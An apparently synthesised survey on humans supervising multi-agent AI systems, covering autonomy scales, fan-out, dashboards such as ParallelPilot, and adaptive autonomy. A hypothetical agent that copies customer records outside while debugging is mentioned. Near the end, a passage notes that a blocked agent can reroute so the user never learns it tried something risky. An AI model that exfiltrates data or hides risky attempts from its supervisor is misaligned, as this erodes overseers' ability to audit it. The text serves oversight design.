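# Adaptive autonomy and transparent visualisation in the human supervision of multi-agent systems

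## Background: what it means to supervise a group of agents

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that work on one goal and pass results to one another. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and can search the web, edit files and run code as well as answer questions. Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions used by two AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and use of tools. The disagreement has practical effects. Lassiter and Bent cite a user study in which people were unsure of their own role while an agent worked, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. This section uses a broad definition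 from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), in which an agent is a software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment.

Suppose a developer wants the customers of a web shop to be able to save a search and come back to it later. She gives this goal to one agent, the orchestrator, which divides it into tasks, assigns them to other agents, called sub-agents, and collects the results. In this case there are three sub-agents. A backend agent writes the server code that stores the searches, a frontend agent builds the page where customers see them, and a test-writing agent writes automatic checks meant to catch mistakes in both. The developer is the supervisor, the human who oversees the agents, and she is responsible for the code even if she writes none of it.

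The backend and frontend agents can work at the same time once they share a format for a saved search, but the tests need both pieces. A plan graph shows these dependencies. Each task is a node, and an arrow runs from each task to any task that needs its output. Here, arrows run from "fix the data format" to the server code and the page, and from those two to the tests. The developer can use the graph to see which tasks a mistake would affect. A wrong data format would spoil the server code, the page and the tests, while a badly placed button would spoil very little.

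The trace records the steps each agent took, the reasons it stated and the results it got, in whatever form the supervisor sees them. Traces get long. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agent systems, which can log the input, output, time and cost of every agent call. Such logs help programmers debug. The researchers point out that end users may see little of what the agents are doing unless someone turns the logs into explanations or a dashboard.

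Now suppose that the backend agent stores dates as numbers while the frontend agent expects text. The test-writing agent works from the frontend code and invents sample data with the dates as text. Every test passes, and the page breaks for the first real customer. A developer who supervises outcomes judges the finished product. She opens the page with real data, finds the fault and sends the work back. If she supervises the process, she follows the plan and the trace while the work goes on, and she has a chance of noticing that two agents have assumed different formats before either has built much on the assumption. (Machine-learning researchers use similar words for two ways of rewarding a model in training, which is a separate matter.)

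Checking outcomes takes little effort, because the work depends on the size of the product and hardly at all on the number of steps behind it. But it happens late, and some faults never show in the product. If an agent copied customer records to an outside service while debugging, the saved-search page would still work. Following the process can reveal such faults, but each agent the developer adds means more to read.

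### Three ways to describe autonomy

An agent's level of autonomy is how much it may decide and do before a human has a say. The best-known scale for it comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and of the mechanical arms and sensors on them. It dealt partly with supervisory control, where the operator gives instructions from time to time and a computer handles the movements in between. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular view at the time that a system was either automated or not.

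The scale has ten levels, given here in the version that most later writers reproduce. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it acts and informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 it acts and informs the person only if it judges that it should. At level 10 it decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

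Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, to which *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the scale was never meant to do so in the original report. The scale also describes one person and one computer, and several of its levels work differently when the computer is replaced by three agents. Level 5 becomes a queue of requests for approval. Level 6 is worse because silence counts as consent, so while the developer reads the backend agent's trace, she is consenting to whatever the frontend agent proposes in the meantime. Level 8 assumes that she knows which agent to ask, and when.

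Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scheme in 2000. They divided an automated system's work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level, so one system can be highly automated in analysis and barely automated in action. The test-writing agent might collect every error message and work out the likely causes without help, then propose a repair that it has no permission to apply. A deployment script does no analysis but, once someone starts it, changes the live website by itself. A single level for either system would not show at which stage the supervisor's judgement enters, which is what she most needs to know.

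Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role instead of the machine's. To show that the levels do not depend on the agent's ability, they give the same model, with the same tools on the same computer, the same request at every level, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. What happens to the plan at each level shows clearly how the levels differ.

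| Level and user's role | What happens to the plan | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user makes it; the agent helps on demand | Planning, and a say before any action |
| 2, collaborator | The agent drafts it; the user edits it and takes some of the tasks | Taking over and handing back work; a shared view of progress |
| 3, consultant | The agent drafts it, and redrafts it when the user asks for changes | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
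| 4, approver | The agent displays it and proceeds | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set |
| 5, observer | The agent makes it and alters it along the way | An emergency off switch |

On this view, a very capable agent can have a low level of autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action, and a weak agent can run alone on a simple task. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which grows with the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day unsupervised.

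Separating autonomy from capability is useful, but the two are not fully independent. To find an agent's autonomy level, Feng and colleagues propose letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, and then with more and more human help, until it passes some threshold of success. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5. But this test measures how much help an agent needs, which depends heavily on how capable it is. A more modest claim still holds, which is that capability limits how much autonomy is sensible, and developers choose the level within that limit. The essay is conceptual and reports no experiment on whether people supervise better at one level than at another.

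Feng and colleagues' most important point for groups of agents is that a user is whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so an orchestrator is the user of its sub-agents. A frontend agent that asks for approval at every turn would rank low on their autonomy scale even if the orchestrator gave every approval and the developer never saw the requests. The developer might be an approver for the orchestrator and have no role towards its sub-agents. Feng and colleagues add that a system made up only of level 1 agents would stall, with every agent waiting for instructions, while one made up only of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would find it hard to steer, debug or audit.

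Real software has this layered structure. In AutoGen, each agent has a setting that makes it ask for human input after every step, only when the work is due to end, or never. Cihon and colleagues describe systems in which one agent talks to the human while running numerous sub-agents that take no direct human input, and they warn that the presence of a human somewhere in the loop may therefore reveal little about oversight. When they scored the code of ten applications built on AutoGen, they placed seven in the category where agents never consult the user. Ten applications from one framework are a small sample, and several were platforms that users can configure in other ways. None of the three scales settles whether an agent that asks for approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks after each mouse click. Cihon and colleagues think the answer might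 depend on what kind of action the approval precedes.

### Situation awareness

The level of autonomy determines when the supervisor may step in. Whether she can do so sensibly depends on what she knows at that moment, which human-factors researchers call situation awareness. The standard account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three parts: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next.

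The mismatched dates show how a supervisor can have one of these parts without the others. The developer may perceive that the backend agent has changed the stored format, because a line in the trace records it. To understand the change, she has to connect it with the frontend agent's work, which is in a different trace. To anticipate the consequence, she has to see that the tests will pass anyway, because the test-writing agent made up its own data. With a complete log, she can perceive the change with almost no effort, but she still has to understand it and anticipate its consequence herself.

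Situation awareness is a state of the person, while transparency is how far a system lets its supervisor understand what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Even when a system is quite transparent, a supervisor who isn't paying attention can lack situation awareness. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 essay on the "ironies" of automation that people who mostly watch a machine get too little practice to take over from it. If she was right, their awareness also tends to be weakest when it matters most.

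### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

Well before language models, researchers disagreed about whether people should hand work to software agents at all. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the question before conference audiences.

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. In this approach, the things a user cares about are visible on the screen, she acts on them by pointing, each action is small, quick and reversible, and the display responds within a tenth of a second. His best example was a plot of 4,700 young offenders, with age along one axis and the number of days until a decision on their treatment along the other. The rules allowed 25 days, and the plot clearly showed that a great many cases had taken longer. His team at first took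 some odd lines in the plot for a bug, but clicking on them showed that the cases all came from one county on one day, with the same charge of possessing narcotics, because they resulted from drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns people notice at a glance. He recommended giving an overview first, then letting people zoom in, filter out what they do not want and call up details as they need them. Underlying his defence was the moral argument that people who feel in control of a system can take responsibility for what they decide with it.

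Maes thought this style of working was out of date. It came from a time when one person used one computer and every file stayed where that person had put it. The Web changed constantly, had no overall structure and was made by thousands of people, so she thought nobody could visualise it. Computer users were also becoming less expert and had more to keep track of. Past a certain workload, she argued, a person has to delegate, as a professor does with students. Her agents would learn a user's habits, take the initiative and keep running while the user did something else. One of them, Letizia, tracked which web pages someone read and looked ahead through the links on the current page.

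An accident at the second debate illustrates the difficulty better than either speech. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague was taking pictures with it at the time, and nearly all of them were blurred because he did not know that the camera focused on whatever was at the centre of the frame. Shneiderman later blamed the colleague, himself for not explaining the camera, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

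Both arguments are stronger when there are several agents. Maes's point about overload applies twice, since the developer delegates because she cannot do all the work, and the agents then produce more than she can read. Her shop's code now changes without her having changed it, as Maes said of the Web. Shneiderman's conditions are also harder to meet. An action is no longer easy to reverse once another agent has built on it, and instant feedback is of little use when the consequence appears an hour later in another agent's work. The broken page could be the fault of any of three sub-agents, the orchestrator that never fixed the format, or the developer.

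Yet his remedy, an overview with details on demand, looks like a natural way to watch the agents he distrusted. It may not work, because his plot of offenders had two obvious axes, age and number of days, and the right axes for a group of agents halfway through a job are much less obvious. Still, the two positions are no longer incompatible. A person can delegate the work and manipulate the delegation directly, by editing the plan, stopping one agent or narrowing what another may do.

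How much control the supervisor gives up, and how much efficiency this gains, depends partly on fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise at once without neglecting any of them. It also depends on whether two remedies improve the trade-off. One is adaptive autonomy, a level of autonomy that either the software or the supervisor can change during the work. The other is a display that makes the agents' goals, plan, progress and conflicts quick to grasp. Either remedy could also make the trade-off worse, because the supervisor has to keep track of a level that shifts by itself, and every display takes time to read.

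## How many agents one person can supervise

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding robot swarms, credits fan-out to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed the measure in 2003 for robots of a single kind. Fan-out depends on two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then takes to restore it, including finding out what is wrong, deciding what to do and telling the agent.

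Suppose that each of the web-shop developer's agents works acceptably for 9 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of her attention. When she has finished with one agent, she has 9 minutes until it needs her again, and in that time she can attend to three others for 3 minutes each. She can therefore supervise four. In general, NT/IT other agents fit into the neglect time of one, and adding that one back gives the formula:

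FO = NT/IT + 1

But four agents would keep the developer busy for the whole of every 12-minute cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aircraft), by Cummings and Mitchell (2008), cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The developer is busy 75% of the time with three agents and 50% with two, so by that standard she should stop at two or, at a stretch, three.

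A designer can raise fan-out by building agents that need help less often or by making each intervention shorter. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan for itself and 1.66 for one that could not. In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one operator could control anywhere from 1 to 12 aircraft. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in a simulated search, and they suspected that this plateau depended heavily on the task. The number of agents one person can supervise therefore depends on the task, the agents and the interface.

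For agents built on language models, interaction time depends a good deal on how much the supervisor reads. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. A supervisor would therefore need more than six minutes to read what an agent writes in one minute of continuous output. At these rates the formula gives a fan-out of 1.1 to 1.2, so a developer who insists on reading everything can barely supervise a second agent. Anyone who runs four busy agents is probably leaving most of their output unread and trusting that the work is acceptable.

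Researchers still use this kind of estimate to plan for real machines. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, used it to choose fleet sizes. In its pilot sessions, a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Replanning a route took about 51 seconds and flying a drone by hand took about 38, including 5 seconds to regain situation awareness. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements of one robot to make a similar calculation for ten robots practising tasks at the same time. One operator would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. At those rates, one person could supervise more than thirty robots. But the paper warns that these are averages, which don't limit how many robots might need help at once.

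### Time lost to waiting

If two agents need the developer at once, one of them has to wait. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes a mild case, in which one person guided four robots as they pushed objects in clutter. The 20 scenes took at most 25 minutes of the person's time, compared with 100 minutes when the person guided one robot at a time. With four robots, however, the wait for human input averaged 15 seconds, planning took slightly longer and the success rate was lower.

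Cummings and Mitchell put waiting into the formula. A vehicle may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another vehicle, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. (It also waits while the operator thinks, but interaction time already includes that.) If WT stands for the time lost in queues and to not noticing, fan-out becomes:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If every intervention by the developer comes 3 minutes late, her fan-out falls from 4 to 9/(3 + 3) + 1, which is 2.5.

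To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or pilot training, each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. The aircraft flew themselves. The operators changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most conditions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Three people worked from a table of the schedule, three from a coloured timeline of it, and three from a timeline on which the computer marked upcoming busy periods and suggested changes. For the last three, the computer armed and fired by itself unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds, much like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

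Delays caused by operators not noticing that an aircraft needed attention averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues and 82 for the interaction itself. In the harder sessions, which had 13 unexpected changes of plan instead of 7, these delays made up 72% of the time aircraft spent waiting. Counting waiting time lowered the estimated capacity by between 36% and 67%, and even the operators whose computer acted by itself lost 36%. The operators who received suggestions did badly in the harder sessions. They spent their spare time adjusting the schedule to avoid later busy periods, lost track of what the aircraft were doing, and then had several difficult problems to solve at once. Three people per condition are too few to rank the four kinds of help, but failure to notice accounted for a similar share of the waiting time in all of them.

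The revised formula treats every minute an agent waits as a minute the supervisor loses. This is reasonable when the supervisor hasn't noticed that an agent needs attention, since Cummings and Mitchell counted that time only when the supervisor was doing nothing else. It is less accurate for queues, because the supervisor is usefully busy with one agent while another waits. Whether a queue does harm depends on what the waiting agent does in the meantime. An aircraft keeps flying, perhaps in the wrong direction, whereas a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question only finishes later.

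In software, an agent that needs help but keeps working is worse than one that stops. When the web shop's backend agent introduced the mismatched dates, its neglect time was over, but it carried on and nothing on the developer's screen showed that it needed help. The longer she takes to notice, the more work someone will have to redo. Forcing the agent to stop at set points would limit the damage but cause more interruptions, and choosing those points is a separate problem.

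### When agents depend on one another

The fan-out formula assumes that agents are alike and independent, so the tenth needs as much attention as the second. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), a survey of how people control large groups of robots, places this assumption in a wider scheme based on how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, *n*. The scheme uses the notation that computer scientists apply to the running time of programs.

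The operator's effort can stay constant as robots are added, written O(1). For example, an operator who marks an area on a map can send any number of robots to search it with one action, provided that the robots can avoid collisions on their own. Effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, or O(n), when they search separate areas and each needs the same attention in turn, or when a person has to authorise every release of a weapon. Fan-out describes this proportional case. Effort grows faster than proportionally, O(>n), when robots have to coordinate but can only do so through the operator, as when one person steers several robots pushing the same box. Each additional robot then needs attention itself and increases the attention the others need.

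A small change to the developer's case shows how much this can reduce fan-out. Suppose she has to compare each agent's work with that of the others, which adds one minute to an intervention for every other agent. With two agents, an intervention takes 4 minutes instead of 3, and she copes easily. With three agents it takes 5, so while one agent works for its 9 minutes, the other two need 10 minutes of her time, and she can't keep up. Her fan-out has dropped from 4 to just under 3, even with no waiting time included. If she can divide the work so that the agents have nothing to reconcile, she can supervise four again.

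Supervising more robots may feel harder even when giving commands takes no more effort. *From One to Many* (2024), an experiment on robot swarms of different sizes, reports that people found the task harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. Their emotional arousal also increased with more robots.

### What an orchestrator changes

An orchestrator keeps the developer's effort closer to constant as the number of sub-agents grows, because she states one goal whether there are three or ten. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes the same effect in robots, where sending one command to many of them reduces the interaction time per robot and raises fan-out. An orchestrator can also let the group run longer without the developer's attention. If a sub-agent asks which date format to use, the orchestrator can act as its user, in Feng and colleagues' sense,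 and answer without involving the developer.

But someone still has to judge whether the server code, the page and the tests are any good. For a swarm, a summary can be enough. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators controlled a foraging swarm about as well when they saw only its average position and direction as when they saw every robot's position. This works because the robots are interchangeable. Sub-agents with different tasks can't be averaged this way, so their orchestrator can only select what to report, and it may leave out the mismatched dates.

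Intervening also becomes harder. Kolling and colleagues note that when an operator has to split a swarm and command its parts separately, the effort again grows almost in proportion to the swarm's size, or faster. Likewise, a developer who needs to correct one sub-agent must first find out what the orchestrator told it, what it has done since and what the others have built on the result. OrchVis, a system that shows the supervisor the orchestrator's plan, is designed to make this easier. An orchestrator therefore seems likely to make interventions rarer but longer.

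An orchestrator can also cause several agents to need help at once, whereas the formula works best when they need it at different times. If the orchestrator gives all three sub-agents a poor specification, their neglect times end together, and the developer faces the longest possible queue.

### ParallelPilot

Many developers run several coding agents in separate windows and coordinate the work themselves, without an orchestrator. In June 2026 Long and colleagues interviewed 14 such developers at their own organisation, Microsoft Research. Half were research interns studying for a PhD. On average, the developers estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several agents at once and 49% with a single agent. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions. Most had run more at some point, and one sent small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

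The developers started extra agents to avoid sitting idle while the first one worked, filling its neglect time as the formula suggests. This spare time could disappear quickly. One developer who ran five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

Long and colleagues derived five practices from the interviews: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. The developers planned by choosing tasks that could run side by side, often one to watch closely and others to check later, and by preparing the files and success criteria each agent would need. Eleven of them isolated the agents by dividing the code or the tasks so that no two agents touched the same output. One developer had let agents overlap in the same repository and found that reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another, an example of the faster-than-proportional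 growth in effort that Kolling and colleagues describe.

Logging made up for poor memory. Seven developers kept text files of decisions and results for themselves and for the next agent, and one admitted forgetting what they had told an agent by the time they returned to its window. Ten arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance. Triaging meant deciding which agent needed attention now. Developers stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took much longer than expected. They most consistently missed questions and errors, which needed the quickest response. An agent could therefore be stuck for some time before its developer returned to the window, and this kind of delay dominated Cummings and Mitchell's results.

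Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a web application that runs beside a developer's usual coding tools. It has three components:

- The planning interface takes a list of tickets (written requests for changes to the software) and draws a plan graph, which also marks tickets that would change the same file. A timeline assigns the tickets to agents. The developer can edit the plan.
- The run-logger keeps a full record of each session, a medium-length summary of its decisions and progress, and a one-line summary.
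- The dashboard shows each task as a card under "Done", "Running Now" or "Next". A card blinks when its agent has asked a question, hit an error or been inactive for too long. When an agent reports that it has finished, the dashboard asks the developer to check the result, but it does not test whether the work is correct.

Sixteen developers from the same company tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. Each worked on two small projects, a dating application and a shopping application, with six tickets and 20 minutes per project. They used ParallelPilot for one project and only GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, for the other. Long and colleagues varied the order and the pairing of tool and project between participants.

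| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Participants who finished all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 | Not tested |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
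| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

Participants completed tickets 63% faster with the tool and, at their peak, ran about one more agent at the same time. They did not feel significantly more in control, or feel that their attempts to redirect an agent worked significantly better.

Long and colleagues did not measure neglect time, interaction time or waiting, so we can only infer which term of the formula changed. The large rise in the rating for noticing suggests that waiting fell. However, the developers whose ratings of monitoring improved most did not have significantly larger gains in measured output. Output rose most among those whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most, with a correlation of 0.62 for tickets per minute. This suggests that much of the gain came from the plan, which kept agents out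 of each other's files. That would lengthen neglect time and reduce the effort of reconciling their work. Correlations among 16 people are weak evidence, and the study only compared working with the whole tool to working without it, so it cannot separate the effects of the plan and the dashboard.

ParallelPilot probably helped least with interaction time. Switching between sessions became less disruptive, so developers may have reached the right window sooner, but deciding what to do there seems to have been no easier. Nine of the 16 participants saw no difference in how easily they could verify the agents' output, four preferred ParallelPilot for this, and three preferred to work without it. Some said that checking each session by hand had kept them familiar with the work, and one described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation". If they are right, a tool that shortens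 the wait before an intervention may also lengthen interventions that require understanding the code.

The rise from 2.31 to 3.25 agents is also weaker evidence of greater capacity than it looks. ParallelPilot's plans use three agents unless the user changes them, so participants may have accepted that default. And a peak count includes agents that the developer is neglecting, which fan-out excludes by definition.

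The tasks were short and favoured speed. A developer has little time in 20 minutes to forget what an agent was doing, so the study may understate how much the logs would help in a normal week. The limit of six tickets capped the scores of people who finished early, which happened more often with the tool. All the participants worked for the company that built the tool, and 15 of the 16 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel.

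A more serious limitation for estimating fan-out is that nobody had to review the code or merge the agents' changes. Long and colleagues confirmed that each completed ticket matched a change in the code, but they did not measure how accurately the developers verified those changes. Review takes up a large part of interaction time in real work. The rate of 0.445 tickets per minute is therefore how fast developers and agents produced changes, and developers who had to verify every change would have completed fewer tickets per minute.

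### Supervision over days

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for inviting speakers to academic events. One agent tracks who has replied, proposes the next step and drafts the emails. Two PhD students used the system to organise three real events over 7, 4 and 12 days, with 6 to 11 invited speakers each, and they approved every action before the agent took it.

The organisers supervised one coordinating agent and many email conversations, so the deployments give no value for fan-out, but they show how different the numbers can be outside coding. A speaker may take days to answer, during which the conversation can safely go unattended, while approving a draft may take a minute. By the formula, one person could handle a great many such conversations. The difficulty is remembering where each one stands, and the agent and its display kept track of much of that.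 For example, one organiser could check the status of the invitations without searching his inbox.

DoubleAgents also uses each intervention to prevent later ones. If a speaker asks to present by video and no existing rule covers the request, the agent stops and asks the organiser. The system then stores the answer as a rule and applies it when another speaker asks. In terms of the formula, each intervention lengthens later neglect time. However, each organiser spent more than two hours on simulated invitations before the agent handled real ones, and fan-out excludes this preparation time.

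In a separate laboratory study, ten people used the system with simulated speakers on two consecutive days. Their comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose to nearly 6.8 on a seven-point scale, but their comfort with letting it also send them reached only about 4.3. For emails that asked a speaker to clarify something, their comfort hardly changed, because the agent had to judge what was unclear and how to ask. The interventions that remain after a system has learned the routine cases may therefore take the most thought, in which case a supervisor who estimates her interaction time from the easy early cases will set her fan-out too high.

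Both organisers were pleased with the system, and one said it had saved a lot of time. But neither organised a comparable event without it, and the evidence is mostly their own impressions. A longer deployment was less encouraging. In *ParallelPilot*, Long and colleagues cite a six-week trial by Kitano and colleagues in which three research agents worked at the same time, and their users could not manage the resulting "overwhelming information". Most of the developers at Microsoft Research usually ran the same number of agents.

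## Who changes the level of autonomy, and on what signal

A person who can't read everything that several agents produce can let them decide more when she is busy and less when a mistake would be serious. The web-shop developer might approve every change while her agents decide how to store the data, but let them adjust the page layout without her approval. A person or a program has to change their level of autonomy at the right moment.

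Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) describe adaptive systems by what triggers a change and which parts of their behaviour they can change. A working design also needs a rule that connects the trigger to the change, and a notice to the supervisor. For example, the trigger might be the number of questions waiting for the supervising developer. When more than three are waiting, the rule might raise the agents' level of autonomy so that they can settle layout matters without her, and a message would tell her about the change.

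Changing the level of autonomy affects the next reading of the signal. Agents that are allowed to decide layout on their own ask fewer questions, so the number of questions falls below three, the rule restores the old level, and the questions pile up again. Engineers usually prevent this switching back and forth by setting one threshold for raising the level and a lower one for restoring it.

In system-set autonomy, the software reads the signal and changes the level, whereas in user-set autonomy the supervisor does both. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) gives the example of an aircraft's autopilot, which the pilot can adjust at any time.

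### The signals and how they misfire

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists four basic signals for changing the level of autonomy: critical events, the operator's measured performance, the operator's physiology, and the predictions of a model of the operator. Designers can also combine them. For software agents, the signals also include the agent's own uncertainty and the stakes of its next action.

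A critical event is the simplest signal. An aircraft might switch on all its defences when an attack begins, and a coding agent might have to start asking permission once its task involves the customer database. Someone has to anticipate the event, though, and few developers would anticipate two agents assuming different date formats. Parasuraman and colleagues add that such a rule makes the same change whether the operator is idle or overloaded.

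Measured performance does reflect the operator's state, but it can fall for opposite reasons. A developer who misses an agent's question may have too much to do, or she may have stopped watching because the agents rarely ask anything. Giving the agents more autonomy would help her if she is overloaded, but would make her inattention worse if she has stopped watching.

Adjusting the level of autonomy to the operator's performance can also bias it upward. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviews a series of US Air Force experiments with simulated drones. In one of them, the software adjusted the automation of an image-analysis task to the operator's performance on five kinds of task. Operators performed better than with a fixed level, and they preferred the adaptive system. But the software raised the level more often than it lowered it. Ruff and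 Calhoun explain that people tend to perform better with more automation, which made the threshold for lowering the level harder to meet. In the next experiment, the researchers made the level easier to lower than to raise, and operators spent more of their time at lower levels.

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* reports that most designs are meant to respond to workload, which it describes as hard to make concrete. Performance and physiological measures are both used as proxies for workload. Heart rate, for example, responds to mental effort, but also to excitement and coffee.

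A system can use a model to predict when the supervisor will struggle and change the level of autonomy beforehand. The fan-out formula could serve as a crude model, with autonomy rising whenever a fourth agent starts work. But as Parasuraman and colleagues point out, such a model applies the same rule to every supervisor. Autonomy would rise at the same point for an expert who could manage six agents and a beginner who was already struggling with two.

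An agent's own uncertainty seems a natural signal because the agent can ask for help when it needs it, but this signal can miss disagreements between confident agents. In the case of the mismatched dates, each agent's format was sound by itself, so neither had a reason to be uncertain.

Finally, the signal can be the action itself. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes a review mode in which a classifier judges actions that existing permissions don't cover. By the company's figures, the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it judges, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations in this mode. These figures don't show how many harmful actions get through. When the classifier blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent can often take a safer route. This spares the user an interruption, but the user may never learn that the agent first tried something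 risky.

### An experiment with a measured signal

Parasuraman and colleagues tested system-set autonomy in a simulated reconnaissance mission with one uncrewed aircraft and one ground vehicle. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 each completed twelve five-minute missions. In each one, they had to identify 20 targets seen from the aircraft, deal with seven stops by the ground vehicle and respond to radio messages that used their call sign. They also watched a map on which an icon moved eight times per mission, and pressed the space bar when they noticed a move. The system used the number of moves they noticed as the signal for changing the level of autonomy.

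The three conditions began to differ after four moves, about halfway through the mission. In the manual condition, people continued without help. In the static condition, software took over identifying the targets for everyone. In the adaptive condition, it did so only for people who had noticed fewer than half of the moves. A spoken and written message announced the help, which lasted until the end of the mission.

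| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, rated from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of help beat manual work on all three measures. Adaptive help also beat static help on map changes and workload, but the difference on the questions was not significant. The paper reports a 54% gain over static help in map changes, but a rise from 42.9% to 57.8% is a gain of about 35%.

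More seriously, the static and adaptive conditions were almost the same. Most people noticed so few moves that the help came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the static ones. The results did not change when the researchers left out the participants who had gone without help. A better-timed change of level therefore cannot explain why people did better in the adaptive condition, since they did so even when they received the same help at the same time. The experiment is good evidence that taking a task away from a busy supervisor helps her with the rest, but weak evidence that the signal matters. It did not test whether the software could hand the task back.

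Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested the signal more directly. They suspected that operators might benefit simply because a changing level holds their attention. The level followed performance in one group and changed with time in the other. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. With only 24 participants, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The level also changed more often in the group whose performance controlled it, so the researchers recommended a cleaner test that would match participants in pairs and use one person's performance to determine the changes both received. A designer who proposes an elaborate signal should have to show that it works better than changing the level on a timer.

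### Surprise against extra work

When the system sets the level of autonomy, the supervisor doesn't have to choose it, but she still has to know what it is. If the backend agent asked before every database change this morning, the developer may assume it still does, even if the system has since raised its autonomy. Human-factors researchers call an action based on such a false belief a mode error.

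Ruff and Calhoun found signs of such errors when operators first assigned tasks to drones and then planned their routes. Operators did better when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. Ruff and Calhoun warn that frequent, detailed adjustments could add more confusion than they reduce workload. In a group of agents, every sub-agent can have its own level, so the supervisor has more settings to mix up.

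A notice that the level of autonomy has changed helps only if the operator sees it. In a preliminary experiment with the same simulated mission, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people noticed 35.2% of map changes while they were identifying targets, but only 13.3% when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed. A notice about autonomy is likely to compete with other events in the same way, because those events often trigger the change in autonomy.

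User-set autonomy avoids this kind of surprise and leaves authority with the supervisor. But she has the least time to think about changing the level when the change would help her most. If four questions were waiting, she would have to stop answering them to decide which agents she can trust to answer their own.

Ruff and Calhoun describe a comparison in which the same people supervised simulated drones under two arrangements. In some sessions, the software set the level of autonomy for the image-analysis task according to their performance. In others, they could change it themselves at any time. When they set the level themselves, they did slightly better at a separate change-detection task but took slightly longer over the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level kept people alert but took some of their time. Both differences were too small to show that either arrangement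 was clearly better.

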